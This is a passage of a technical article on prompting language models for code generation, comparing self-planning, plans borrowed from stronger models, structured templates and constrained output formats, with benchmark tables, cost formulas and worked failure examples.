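Suppose a plan gains an average of 6 points on 150 library tasks, and the standard deviation s is 35 points. The standard error is 35/√150, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 11.6 points. The plan probably helps, but the benefit could be negligible.

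Now suppose that on 150 self-contained functions, with the same s, the plan gains 2 points. The interval for that gain includes zero. To claim that plans help with libraries but not with algorithms, we would need an interval for the difference between the two gains. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of √(2.9² + 2.9²), or about 4, so the interval runs from roughly −4 to 12. The experiment therefore can't show that the plan suits one kind of task better than the other. Jin and colleagues make a claim of this type when they conclude that templates suit standardised tasks and plans suit open-ended ones, but they give no interval for the difference.

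The number of tasks needed depends on how small a gain would matter. If q is the share of tasks on which two methods disagree and δ is the true difference between their pass rates, a test with one run per task has an 80% chance of detecting the difference when n is about:

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the methods disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 tasks, almost exactly the size of BigCodeBench's hard subset, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620. Repeated runs reduce these numbers somewhat by removing part of the randomness in each task's result, but they can't make up for having too few tasks.

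Anyone who compares many prompts should also set some tasks aside. The prompt that scores best out of ten on one set of tasks will look better than it is, partly because it was chosen for a score that includes luck. Testing it once on the tasks set aside gives a fairer estimate of its gain.

Rewording some of the tasks and running them again also helps. Liu and colleagues' changes are easy to copy, and *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) gives examples of harsher ones, with ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete versions of HumanEval and MBPP tasks. If a few typing errors in the descriptions erase a method's lead, that lead is unlikely to hold in everyday use.

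## Choosing which model writes the plan

Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-Mini to write the plans, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of having a plan from the effect of the planner's strength. Wang and colleagues separated the two by pairing different planners with different coders on the same problems. A model's own plan lowered its score more often than it raised it, but a plan from a much stronger model could double the score.

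### Thirteen models in both roles

The main experiment used 13 models, sorted into groups of similar size or strength. Each model wrote plans for every model in its group, including itself, to turn into code. Ten were open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, three of Google's Gemma-3 and three of Mistral AI's Ministral-3. The other three were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second experiment gave plans from four stronger models to 12 coding models.

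Wang and colleagues used the 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems, which ask for a complete program, and 217 Code2Bench problems, which ask for a single function. The planner wrote three plans for each problem at its default sampling settings. Every coder received the same three plans and wrote one program from each at temperature 0. The score is the average Pass@1 of the three runs. In direct generation, the coder wrote one program. If a model had an optional reasoning mode, Wang and colleagues turned it off for both the planner and the coder.

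Every planner received the same prompt, with no exemplars. In paraphrase, its main rules were:

- Keep the behaviour, edge cases and output format that the problem requires.
- Describe the data structures, the values to keep track of, the control flow and the main operations, in the order they run.
- Write a short numbered list of concrete steps.
- Leave out code, pseudocode, alternative solutions and line-by-line translations of an imagined program.
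- Leave out deliberation, doubts, corrections and abandoned ideas.

These rules ask for more detail than the original self-planning rules did. For the running task, the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number, a plan could be:

1. Set a and b to 1 and a counter to 0.
2. If a is greater than 1 and no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it, add 1 to the counter.
3. If the counter equals n, return a.
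4. Otherwise replace a with b, and b with the old a plus b, then go back to step 2.

The coder has little left to do here except translate the steps into Python.

### When a model plans for itself

Wang and colleagues' main result is that in 27 of the 44 pairings of two different models, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plan as with its own. This supports their conclusion that plans transfer between models, but it only compares one plan with another. Their tables also give each coder's score by direct generation, which shows whether the plan helped.

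Models did better using their own plans than generating code directly in 9 of 26 cases, and worse in the other 17. The results differ sharply by model family. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Family | Cases where its own plan helped | LiveCodeBench | Code2Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 models) | 7 of 8 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3 (3 models) | 0 of 6 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| Ministral-3 (3 models) | 0 of 6 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
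| DeepSeek (2 models) | 0 of 4 | −5.8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 2 | +1.2 | +4.3 |

If plans made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 17 would happen about one time in six, so the total alone is weak evidence that self-planning hurts. Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek did worse in all 16 of their cases, which is much harder to explain by chance, even though the results aren't independent because the models all tried the same problems. Qwen3.5-27B, which planned for itself in the second experiment, gained 1.3 and 0.5 points, in line with the older Qwen models.

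DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the largest loss, falling from 65.14% to 56.57% on LiveCodeBench, or from 114 solved problems to 99. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gain, rising from 36.87% to 41.17% on Code2Bench, or about nine more problems.

The losses may have occurred partly because direct generation left room for some reasoning. The coder could write up to 8,192 tokens, and the evaluation used only the last block of code in its answer, so a model could work through the problem in prose first. The planning prompt didn't allow this, because the planner had to commit to an approach without comparing it with others, and the coder received that approach as settled. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues don't report how often models reasoned in their direct answers.

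Only 16 of the 44 mixed pairings beat the coder's direct-generation score, while one tied and 27 fell below it. Some of the gains listed in the tables are therefore losses compared with direct generation. For example, Ministral-3-3B scored 23.96% on Code2Bench with plans from Qwen3-4B. The table lists this as a 30.0% relative gain over the 18.43% it scored with its own plans, but it scored 24.88% with direct generation.

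Hadhoud and colleagues found similarly mixed results on their contest problems. Eight models scored higher with their own explanation of the solution, ten scored lower and one scored the same. The advantage of the Qwen models may not carry over to other problems, since Qwen3-8B was among the ten, though it lost only two problems out of 83.

### Plans from a stronger model

In the second experiment, the four planners were Qwen3.5-27B, the two DeepSeek models and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives Pass@1 in percent for five of the 12 coders and the average for all 12. The first four columns of scores are for LiveCodeBench and the last two for Code2Bench.

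| Coder | Direct generation | Plan by Qwen3.5-27B | Plan by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Plan by GPT-5.6 Sol | Code2Bench, direct | Code2Bench, plan by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 37.71 | 40.95 | 50.10 | 24.88 | 34.56 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86 | 25.14 | 27.24 | 26.10 | 21.20 | 29.80 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57 | 38.48 | 44.57 | 56.57 | 30.41 | 39.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.86 | 48.19 | 55.81 | 68.00 | 34.10 | 38.10 |
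| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29 | 50.86 | 59.43 | 71.05 | 34.56 | 38.40 |
| Average of 12 coders | 30.81 | 38.89 | 42.94 | 51.76 | 28.72 | 36.23 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, Qwen3-4B doubled its LiveCodeBench score, and Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its own plans (71.05% against 66.86%).

A model's coding score is a poor guide to the quality of its plans. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same by direct generation on LiveCodeBench (65.14% and 65.71%), but the 12 coders averaged nearly nine points less with V4.1-Flash's plans than with Sol's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 53.71% directly, yet its plans were about as useful as those of V4.1-Flash (an average of 42.69%). V4.1-Flash's plans seem to be much weaker than its code, which may be why its score fell so much when it planned for itself.

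Plans from a weaker model can lower a stronger coder's score. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.8-27B fell 7.4 points with plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell 5.7 points with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Code2Bench, the losses were much smaller, and Qwen3.8-27B gained half a point.

*Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, solved 25.2% without a plan, 23.2% with its own plans and 36.4% with plans from the larger GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% without a plan, 76.2% with its own plans and 69.6% with Llama's plans.

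### The same template from a weak and a strong model

Jin and colleagues varied the model that wrote the plan and kept the plan's format fixed. They gave their six coders SCoT templates for the HumanEval-XL problems in 12 programming languages. GPT-5-Mini filled in one set of templates, and MSCoT, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained to write them, filled in the other. The coders averaged 71.94% with direct generation, 76.67% with GPT-5-Mini's templates and 69.17% with MSCoT's.

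The published averages give dynamically typed languages too much weight, because most of the entries labelled as statically typed languages are averages over all twelve languages. After correcting for this, GPT-5-Mini's templates raise scores by about 5.2 points and MSCoT's lower them by about 2.2, so the conclusion holds. MSCoT's templates lowered the scores of five of the six coders, and the sixth, GPT-3.5, gained less than a point. MSCoT's templates were also much shorter, averaging 150 tokens against 380 for GPT-5-Mini's, so they may have left out more of the solution.

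*MSCoT* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, reported large gains instead. On the same 12 languages, MSCoT's templates raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B by 13.1 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 10.7. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. In the MSCoT paper, the coder saw a template only after its first program had failed, and problems it had already solved apparently still counted toward its score. A score calculated this way can't fall below the score for direct generation, and none of the 120 scores for individual languages does. Even "Let's think step by step" gained 5.1 and 5.6 points. The results are useful to someone who has tests and can retry failed programs with a template, but they don't show that the template helps on a first attempt.

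Training a planner of this kind costs little. Language models filtered the Python tasks, translated the descriptions into 11 other languages and wrote the templates, which produced 84,000 examples. Fine-tuning took about 12 hours on one graphics card. But fine-tuning on templates evidently did not turn a 7-billion-parameter model into a strong planner. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model that was fine-tuned to make MSCoT, lost 3.8 points when it used MSCoT's templates.

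### How much of the solution is in the plan

Wang and colleagues' two experiments let us separate the effect of planning from the effect of changing the planner. Qwen3-4B scored 24.57% on LiveCodeBench by direct generation, 24.95% with its own plans and 50.10% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own plans added 0.4 points, and switching to GPT-5.6 Sol's plans added another 25.1. Ministral-3-14B lost 3.1 points with its own plans and gained 27.0 from the switch. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the problems in GPT-5.6 Sol's plans.

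One LiveCodeBench problem shows which part of a solution belongs in the plan and which in the program. The task concerns the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence with at most k elements. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed it when generating code directly. Qwen3-8B's plan was to sort the list and count how many subsequences have each element as their largest or smallest, which avoids listing every subsequence. For the list 1, 2, 3 and k = 2, the number 3 is the largest element of three subsequences: 3 alone, 1 with 3, and 2 with 3. In a sorted list, the number of subsequences with a given element as their largest is the number of ways to choose up to k − 1 of the elements before it.

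Qwen3-8B's plan supplied the idea that makes the problem tractable. Ministral-3-8B turned the plan into a correct program, which required working out the counts efficiently and keeping the very large totals within the required range. Qwen3-8B failed to implement its own plan. Ministral's plan took a different approach that didn't work for either coder.

Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert competitive programmer judge 22 explanations that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for contest problems. Of the 15 that described a correct algorithm, 12 led to programs that passed, and none of the seven incorrect ones did. The researchers also gave explanations from five strong models to three other models, which wrote the code. Each of the three did at least as well with any of the five models' explanations as with its own, and in some pairings the coder outscored the model that had written the explanation.

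Some coding models are too weak to benefit much from another model's plans. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma-3-4B gained 7.2 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, while Qwen3-4B gained 25.5. Gemma-3-4B did slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans, and on Code2Bench, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B gained less from GPT-5.6 Sol's plans than from those of any of the other three planners. Very small coding models may need simpler plans. When Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write plans that stated a goal instead of a method, its score with its own plans rose from 23.2% to 30.2%, which was five points above its score without a plan.

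### Why self-planning looked better in 2023

In the original experiment, self-planning raised code-davinci-002's HumanEval score by 12 points, even though the model wrote its own plans. Three differences between that experiment and Wang and colleagues' probably explain most of the contrast in results.

Exemplars are one. Jiang and colleagues gave them to self-planning but not to direct generation, while Wang and colleagues gave them to neither.

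The coder, code-davinci-002, was also much older. It tended to continue a function description straight into code, so a plan was the only reasoning it did beforehand. Newer models have seen a great deal of step-by-step problem solving in training, and some will outline an approach before coding without being asked, in which case a separate plan adds less.

The HumanEval problems were also easier than contest problems. Many of them combine familiar operations, and a short list helps the model include every one, such as the primality check in the running task. A contest problem often depends on one idea, and asking for a list of steps doesn't help a model that lacks that idea.

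The choice of planner already mattered in 2023, however. Code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 both scored 48.1% on HumanEval by direct generation. With four exemplars, text-davinci-002 scored 50.0% using its own plans and 57.1% using code-davinci-002's. The two models were equally good at coding but differed in planning ability, much like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a borrowed plan costs

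Wang and colleagues recommend pairing a large planner with a small coder, on the grounds that the coder can be much smaller than the planner. They don't report token counts or prices, and the arrangement doesn't always save money. Let x, p and c be the number of tokens in the task, the plan and the code. Let i and o be the prices of an input and an output token, with L for the large model and S for the small one. Having the large model write only the plan is cheaper than having it write the code when:

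$$(c - p)\,o_L > (x + p)\,i_S + c\,o_S$$

The right-hand side is always positive, so the code has to be longer than the plan. Suppose a task has 400 tokens and a plan has 380, the average length of GPT-5-Mini's templates. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and the small model's prices are a tenth of the large model's, the split saves money only for programs longer than about 440 tokens. Compared with having the large model write the code directly, the split would cost about 50% more for a 250-token function and about 60% less for a 1,500-token program. Hidden reasoning reduces the saving, because the large model may need about as much of it to write the plan as to write the program.

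A small model following a stronger model's plan may also produce worse code than the stronger model would on its own. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 65.71% of problems by direct generation, while Qwen3-4B solved 50.10% using GPT-5.6 Sol's plans. If GPT-5.6 Sol is available, asking it for the program gives a better result, unless the code is long or has to come from a local model.

A better way to save money is to call the large model only when the small one fails. In *PaT* (Yoon, Lee et al., 2026), the small model writes several programs and runs them against model-generated tests. If one passes them all, the process stops. Otherwise, the large model breaks the problem into smaller ones, and the small model tries each in the same way.

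Scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and the versions of both with added tests. When Qwen3-4B wrote both the plan and the code, this method scored 83.13%, compared with 76.05% for one direct attempt, and cost 4.85 times as much. FunCoder, which always plans first, scored 81.18% at 8.31 times the cost of a direct attempt. When a large model planned and a small one wrote the code, the score came within 1% of using the large model throughout, at 31% of the cost. The method depends on correct generated tests, and a wrong test can trigger unnecessary planning. With Qwen3-4B, the generated tests were all correct for only 63.4% of HumanEval problems.

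Lee and colleagues use a similar sequence, in which the small model tries first with its own plan, then with the large model's plan, and finally the large model takes over. On MBPP, a 2.4-billion-parameter model working with GPT-4o scored 66.4% for $1,279 in fees per million problems, while GPT-4o alone scored 64.0% for $4,889. A similar method without plans scored 63.2% for $1,267, so nearly all the saving came from trying cheap models first, and planning added about three points. These fees exclude the cost of running the small model, and on mathematics problems the sequence took more than twice as long as calling the large model directly.

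### Matching the planner to the coder

Self-planning is a poor default for small coding models, those with up to about 14 billion parameters. It hurt in 11 of the 16 cases for these models, and all five gains came from Qwen3 models. A plan from a much stronger model helps far more, but it is worth using mainly when the small model has to write the code, for example to keep most of the computation on local hardware. Otherwise, it makes sense to let the small model try first and ask for a plan only after its program fails a test.

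Fine-tuning the coder is an alternative, though it did less than a strong plan. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on a million programming examples, which raised its direct score on LiveCodeBench from 14.29% to 20.00%. With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, the model scored 34.48% before fine-tuning and 37.33% after, so the two methods can be combined. The same training lowered Gemma-3-4B's direct score on that benchmark by five points.

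A mid-sized coder, such as one of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, needs a more carefully chosen planner. It can turn a strong plan into a program almost as reliably as a frontier model, and sometimes more reliably, but a bad plan can also hurt its results more. The planner should be clearly stronger than the coder on the kind of problem being solved. The simplest check is to give the coder plans from each candidate planner on a few dozen tasks with tests and compare the results with direct generation, because a planner's own coding score can be a poor guide to how well its plans work.

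Direct generation is the sensible starting point for a frontier coding model. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with its own plans, which required an extra call, but both DeepSeek models did worse with theirs. Having one strong model plan for another may help. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans scored 72.95% on LiveCodeBench, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol with its own plans, but about a point less on Code2Bench.

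Those results come from models with their built-in reasoning off where possible, which isn't how most developers use frontier models. When reasoning models wrote their own explanations first in Hadhoud and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 28.9% to 45.8%, OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.8% to 45.8%, and GPT-5 barely changed. Some of DeepSeek-R1's gain may come from the second call, which gave it another chance to reason about the problem.

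## How plans and templates go wrong, and how it shows

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not why. The plan may have contained a mistake, the coder may not have followed a good plan, or the task may not have needed a plan. The way a program fails often points to the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | The coder left out something the plan took for granted | Run the program on the prompt's examples and give the error message back to the model |
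| The program runs but fails on an unusual input | A missing check, in the plan or the code | Name the case in the task description and the plan |
| Several programs from one plan fail in the same way | A mistake in the plan | Trace the plan by hand on an example, then write a new one |
| Easy functions fail more often with a plan than without | Needless planning | Generate code directly and plan only after a failure |
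| Scores fall after a switch to JSON output | The format | Let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards |

### Crashes and missing checks

Jin and colleagues examined how models fail at writing code when they have a usable template. They gave the same structured chains of thought (SCoTs) to three pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model, on four benchmarks. In 174 cases, only one model in the pair succeeded. They read those cases and sorted the failures by type.

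| Type of failure | Smaller model failed | Larger model failed | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type or boundary error | 71 | 36 | 61.5% |
| Reasoning not carried over into the code | 32 | 5 | 21.3% |
| Logic gap | 10 | 12 | 12.6% |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 4.6% |

In a type or boundary error, the program uses the wrong kind of value or a position that doesn't exist. In one task, the program has to insert a number into a sorted list, and one step of the template is to shift the larger elements to the right. GPT-3.5 did this with the line `lst[index] = lst[index-1]`. Inserting 4 into [1, 3, 5] this way requires moving the 5 to a fourth position, which the list doesn't have, so Python stops with an error. GPT-5 followed the same template but first added a position with `lst.append(None)`.

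When reasoning does not carry over into code, the approach is sound but the code fails, usually because of a missing import, inconsistent variable names or a wrong function signature. In one example, a task about multiplying and simplifying fractions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote an elaborate solution that called `math.gcd()` but did not import `math`, so the program crashed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used a simpler method and imported what it needed. This case is unusual because smaller models made 32 of the 37 errors of this type.

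A logic gap is harder to notice because the program runs normally. One task is to find the second-smallest element of a list. The usual method sets the second-smallest value to infinity and lowers it while scanning the list. In [1, 1] there is no second distinct value, so the result stays at infinity, and the program needs a final check that returns `None` instead. The template called for this kind of check, which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B included but the 7B model left out.

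The first two types make up 83% of the cases, and most of them crash the program. They are the easiest to fix because running the program once on the examples in the prompt will often expose them. A logic gap shows up only if a test covers the missing case. Jin and colleagues suggest reminding small models to import modules and giving them shorter, more concrete steps, and asking large models to check all dependencies and prefer simple solutions. They did not test these suggestions.

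In about a third of the cases, the larger model was the one that failed. (One table gives 55 cases and another 57.) The paper suggests that very large models overcomplicate simple tasks. Chance probably explains some of these failures too, because even two runs of the same model will disagree on some problems.

The 174 cases also leave out most failures. The four benchmarks have 995 problems, or 2,985 comparisons across the three model pairs, and by the paper's scores both models failed in roughly 1,050 of them. A wrong template would tend to mislead both models, so many template errors are probably in that group, which the researchers did not classify. Their percentages describe how coders fail with a template that at least one model could use.

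### Reasoning that was wrong before the code began

*Are They All Good?*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in June 2026, tested three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) on 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects, and on 111 SWE-bench tasks that involve adding a new feature. People then judged whether the reasoning behind each of the 1,023 programs was correct.

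| Benchmark | Reasoning | Programs that passed | Programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | Correct | 170 | 12 |
| CoderEval | Flawed | 25 | 483 |
| New features | Correct | 15 | 44 |
| New features | Flawed | 0 | 274 |

The judges found flaws in 76.4% of the reasoning. Flawed reasoning led to a passing program only 3% of the time. Correct reasoning led to a failing program in 56 of 241 cases, or 23%, although the figure in the paper's text is 18.5%.

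The rate differed widely between the benchmarks. Correct reasoning failed to produce a correct program 7% of the time on CoderEval, but 75% of the time on the new features. A new feature often requires matching changes in several parts of a project, so most of the work can remain after a model finds the right approach.

The judges saw the reference solution and the test results, which may have influenced their ratings. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they rated the reasoning correct for all 70 programs that passed and flawed for all 160 that failed. This match suggests that they sometimes judged the reasoning by the result. By contrast, the students in the study by Xue and colleagues found only a weak link between incomplete reasoning and failure. The 76.4% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

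About 54% of the causes the judges identified lay in the task description rather than in the model. One task asks for a function that checks whether an optimisation module is available, but never names the module. The model used a placeholder, `c_optimizations_module_name`, and the program failed. A plan can't supply a name that isn't in the prompt, so the prompt has to include it. Another 40% lay in the reasoning, which most often left out edge cases or contradicted the prompt. In one example, the prompt said to create any missing folders before writing a file, and the reasoning skipped that step. Comparing the plan with the task description sentence by sentence would catch an omission like this.

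The models rarely noticed these flaws. DeepSeek-R1 failed 160 CoderEval attempts and flagged its own reasoning in 14 of them. A debate flagged 68, with one model defending the reasoning, another attacking it and a third deciding. o1 flagged one of its own 164 failed attempts. The paper's percentages work out as shares of the failed attempts, so they don't show how often a debate would reject sound reasoning.

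When an attempt had failed because of the model's own reasoning, asking the model to correct the steps helped a little. On CoderEval, Gemini reached 5.2% when told only that the steps had problems, 5.7% when told the type of error and 7.4% when given a description of the error. No model exceeded 2.8% on the new features.

These scores may understate the effect. Gemini's 7.4% is 17 of 230 functions, but only about 50 of its failures on CoderEval came from its own reasoning. If it attempted only those, it repaired about a third of them. But twelve of the 17 repairs would also have come with the vaguest feedback, which is little more than a second try, and the most useful feedback requires someone to have already found the mistake.

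### A mistake in the plan becomes a mistake in the program

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI, give a clear example of a copied error. The task is to check whether two words use the same characters. The prompt includes two examples: "abcd" and "ddabc" should return True, and "eabcd" and "ddabc" should return False. The SCoT for this task amounts to:

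```
Input: s0, s1: two strings
Output: True or False
1: Initialize char_set with the characters of s0
2: for each character ch in s1 do
3:     if ch is not in char_set then return False
4: return True
```

The program follows these steps exactly and is wrong. For "eabcd" and "ddabc", every letter of the second word appears in the first, so the program returns True. The template has no step to check that every letter of the first word appears in the second, which would have caught the "e". A correct program needs only one line, `return set(s0) == set(s1)`.

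Tracing the plan on the second example in the prompt would expose this error before any code is written. A person can do this by hand in a minute, and a model can do it too, though less reliably. SCoT's second prompt includes a warning that the template may contain errors, but the model still has to find them.

Without such a check, the best way to tell whether the plan or the coder is at fault is to compare how several programs written from the same plan fail. If they all give the same wrong answer on the same input, the plan is probably at fault. If they fail in different ways, or some pass, the coder probably is. A bad plan should be replaced, preferably with one from a stronger planner.

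Li, Huang and colleagues propose a different kind of plan, called intention chain-of-thought (ICoT). The model states the inputs and required output, then describes the main idea of the algorithm and its running time. For the task above, the idea is to turn both words into sets and compare them, which leaves out the loop where the SCoT went wrong. ICoT scored higher than SCoT in all 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks, by 0.2 to 11.8 percentage points. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the results overlap because two of the benchmarks are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests.

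### Planning an easy function

Extra reasoning can also replace an obvious solution with a wrong one. Another task in the same paper is to check whether a number is divisible by 11. The natural program tests whether `number % 11` is 0. With a chain-of-thought prompt, a model instead added up the digits repeatedly until one remained. That method works for 9 but not for 11. The digits of 11 add up to 2, so the program would report that 11 is not divisible by 11.

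Li, Huang and colleagues call this overthinking and argue that it lowers accuracy on easy tasks. The table shows part of their comparison, with Pass@1 in percent. The MBPP rows cover 427 checked tasks, and McEval here means only the 50 Python problems in that multilingual benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Direct generation | Exemplars with code only | Self-planning | SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
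| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, MBPP | 61.4 | 68.7 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, MBPP | 46.1 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP | 89.0 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, HumanEval | 75.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, HumanEval | 46.0 | 72.7 | 58.9 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval | 85.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, McEval | 26.8 | 31.1 | 25.3 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, McEval | 23.8 | 39.3 | 30.5 | 40.9 |
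| DeepSeek-V3, McEval | 33.2 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 60.0 |

Code-only exemplars are the fairer baseline here. On MBPP, self-planning and SCoT scored 6 to 24 percentage points below them with every model. In Jin and colleagues' results, plans and templates also did slightly worse than direct generation on MBPP.

It is less clear that ease is the reason. Qwen3-8B, asked to label each problem as simple or complex, called 64% of MBPP and 60% of McEval simple. Yet SCoT beat the code-only exemplars on McEval with all three models. The McEval result rests on only 50 problems, but it suggests that something other than ease matters on MBPP. MBPP descriptions are often vague, so a plan may commit the model to one reading of the task.

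The experiment's token limit may also have contributed. The model had 300 tokens for the plan and 300 for the code. Jin and colleagues report an average of 380 tokens for GPT-5-Mini's SCoTs, so some plans may have been cut off. A cut-off plan and an overlong one would both lower the score, but they need opposite remedies. Checking whether outputs end mid-step would distinguish the two.

The proposed remedy, RoutingGen, sends problems labelled simple to a prompt with three code examples and the rest to ICoT. It scored higher than the three-example prompt alone in 16 of 18 comparisons and used 46% fewer tokens on average than the structured methods. On the MBPP tasks in the table, it scored between 1.1 points lower and 1.0 points higher than the three-example prompt, so nearly all the benefit there came from not planning.

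Exactly how the problems are sorted seems to matter little. GPT-4o's labels differed from Qwen3-8B's on 23% of the MBPP problems, but using them changed DeepSeek-Coder's score by only half a point. Someone who has tests can avoid the classifier by planning only after a program fails.

### When the answer has to fit a strict format

SCoT is a soft template, which guides the reasoning without enforcing its form. A prompt can also ask for the answer in a strict format such as JSON. Developers can also enforce the format through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required grammar.

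Suppose a field must contain a whole number, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to an opening quotation mark, 0.3 to "3" and 0.1 to "5". The software blocks the quotation mark and rescales the rest, so "3" now has a probability of 0.75 and "5" has 0.25.

#### The 2024 dispute

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether format limits harm reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared strict JSON output, looser format instructions, and free answers converted to the format in a second step. It concluded that strict formats may hurt tasks that need reasoning but help with classification by narrowing the possible answers. According to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair.

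#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Later work separates two costs that the early argument tended to combine. If A is accuracy, the total loss is:

$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = (A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{asked}}) + (A_{\text{asked}} - A_{\text{enforced}})$$

The first bracket is the cost of asking for the format in the prompt, and the second is the cost of enforcing it.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy on mathematics, science and logic problems. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics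 when the software enforced XML.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Asking three open models for JSON had effects on accuracy ranging from a 3.4-point loss to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy on the same task by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In both studies, the loss in accuracy depended heavily on the model, so an average over models is a poor guide to any one of them.

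Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcing the format of the final answer should not hurt at all. If Y is an answer that fits the grammar, its probability under constrained decoding is:

$$P_C(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

Here Z_t is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at step t, which was 0.4 in the example above. No Z_t is greater than 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability of a correct answer. In their tests with open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the format were the same.

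The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the grammar, that the reasoning before it is the same, and that an answer in a broken format counts as wrong. The last assumption helps explain the disagreement. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave credit for a correct answer even when its format was broken, so enforcing the format could help less in their tests.

The proof also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning. A grammar that forces the reasoning into a certain shape will exclude some good lines of thought along with the bad ones, so it could improve or worsen the results. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped but lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%. Enforcing SCoT as a grammar, instead of letting the model adapt it, would carry the same risk.

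#### What this means for code

Most of these tests involve mathematics or logic, so they apply to code only indirectly. The closest test on code is the Verilog experiment by Collini and colleagues. Asking for labelled fields raised one model's score by 23 points and lowered another's by 42 on the same benchmark.

Enforcement helps more clearly when the output has to be in the enforced format. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested enforcement on 100 tasks that ask for JSON data with particular fields. Enforcing the required fields worked better than enforcing only general JSON syntax, which worked better than no enforcement.

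A correct format does not make the content correct, however. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three closed models on extracting data from audio sources, with and without format enforcement. Enforcement changed the accuracy of the extracted values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Similarly, enforcing Python's grammar would guarantee that a program parses, but it would not have caught the forgotten import or the unsafe indexing described earlier, because both programs are grammatically correct.

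Putting a program inside JSON adds a difficulty of its own. The whole program has to fit into one text field, so the model must write every line break as `\n` and put a backslash before every double quotation mark:

```json
{"reasoning": "Split at the hyphen and keep the first part.",
 "code": "def first(s):\n    return s.split(\"-\")[0]"}
```

The order of the fields also matters, because reasoning that comes after the code cannot improve it. A format that puts the code field first is effectively direct generation followed by an explanation.

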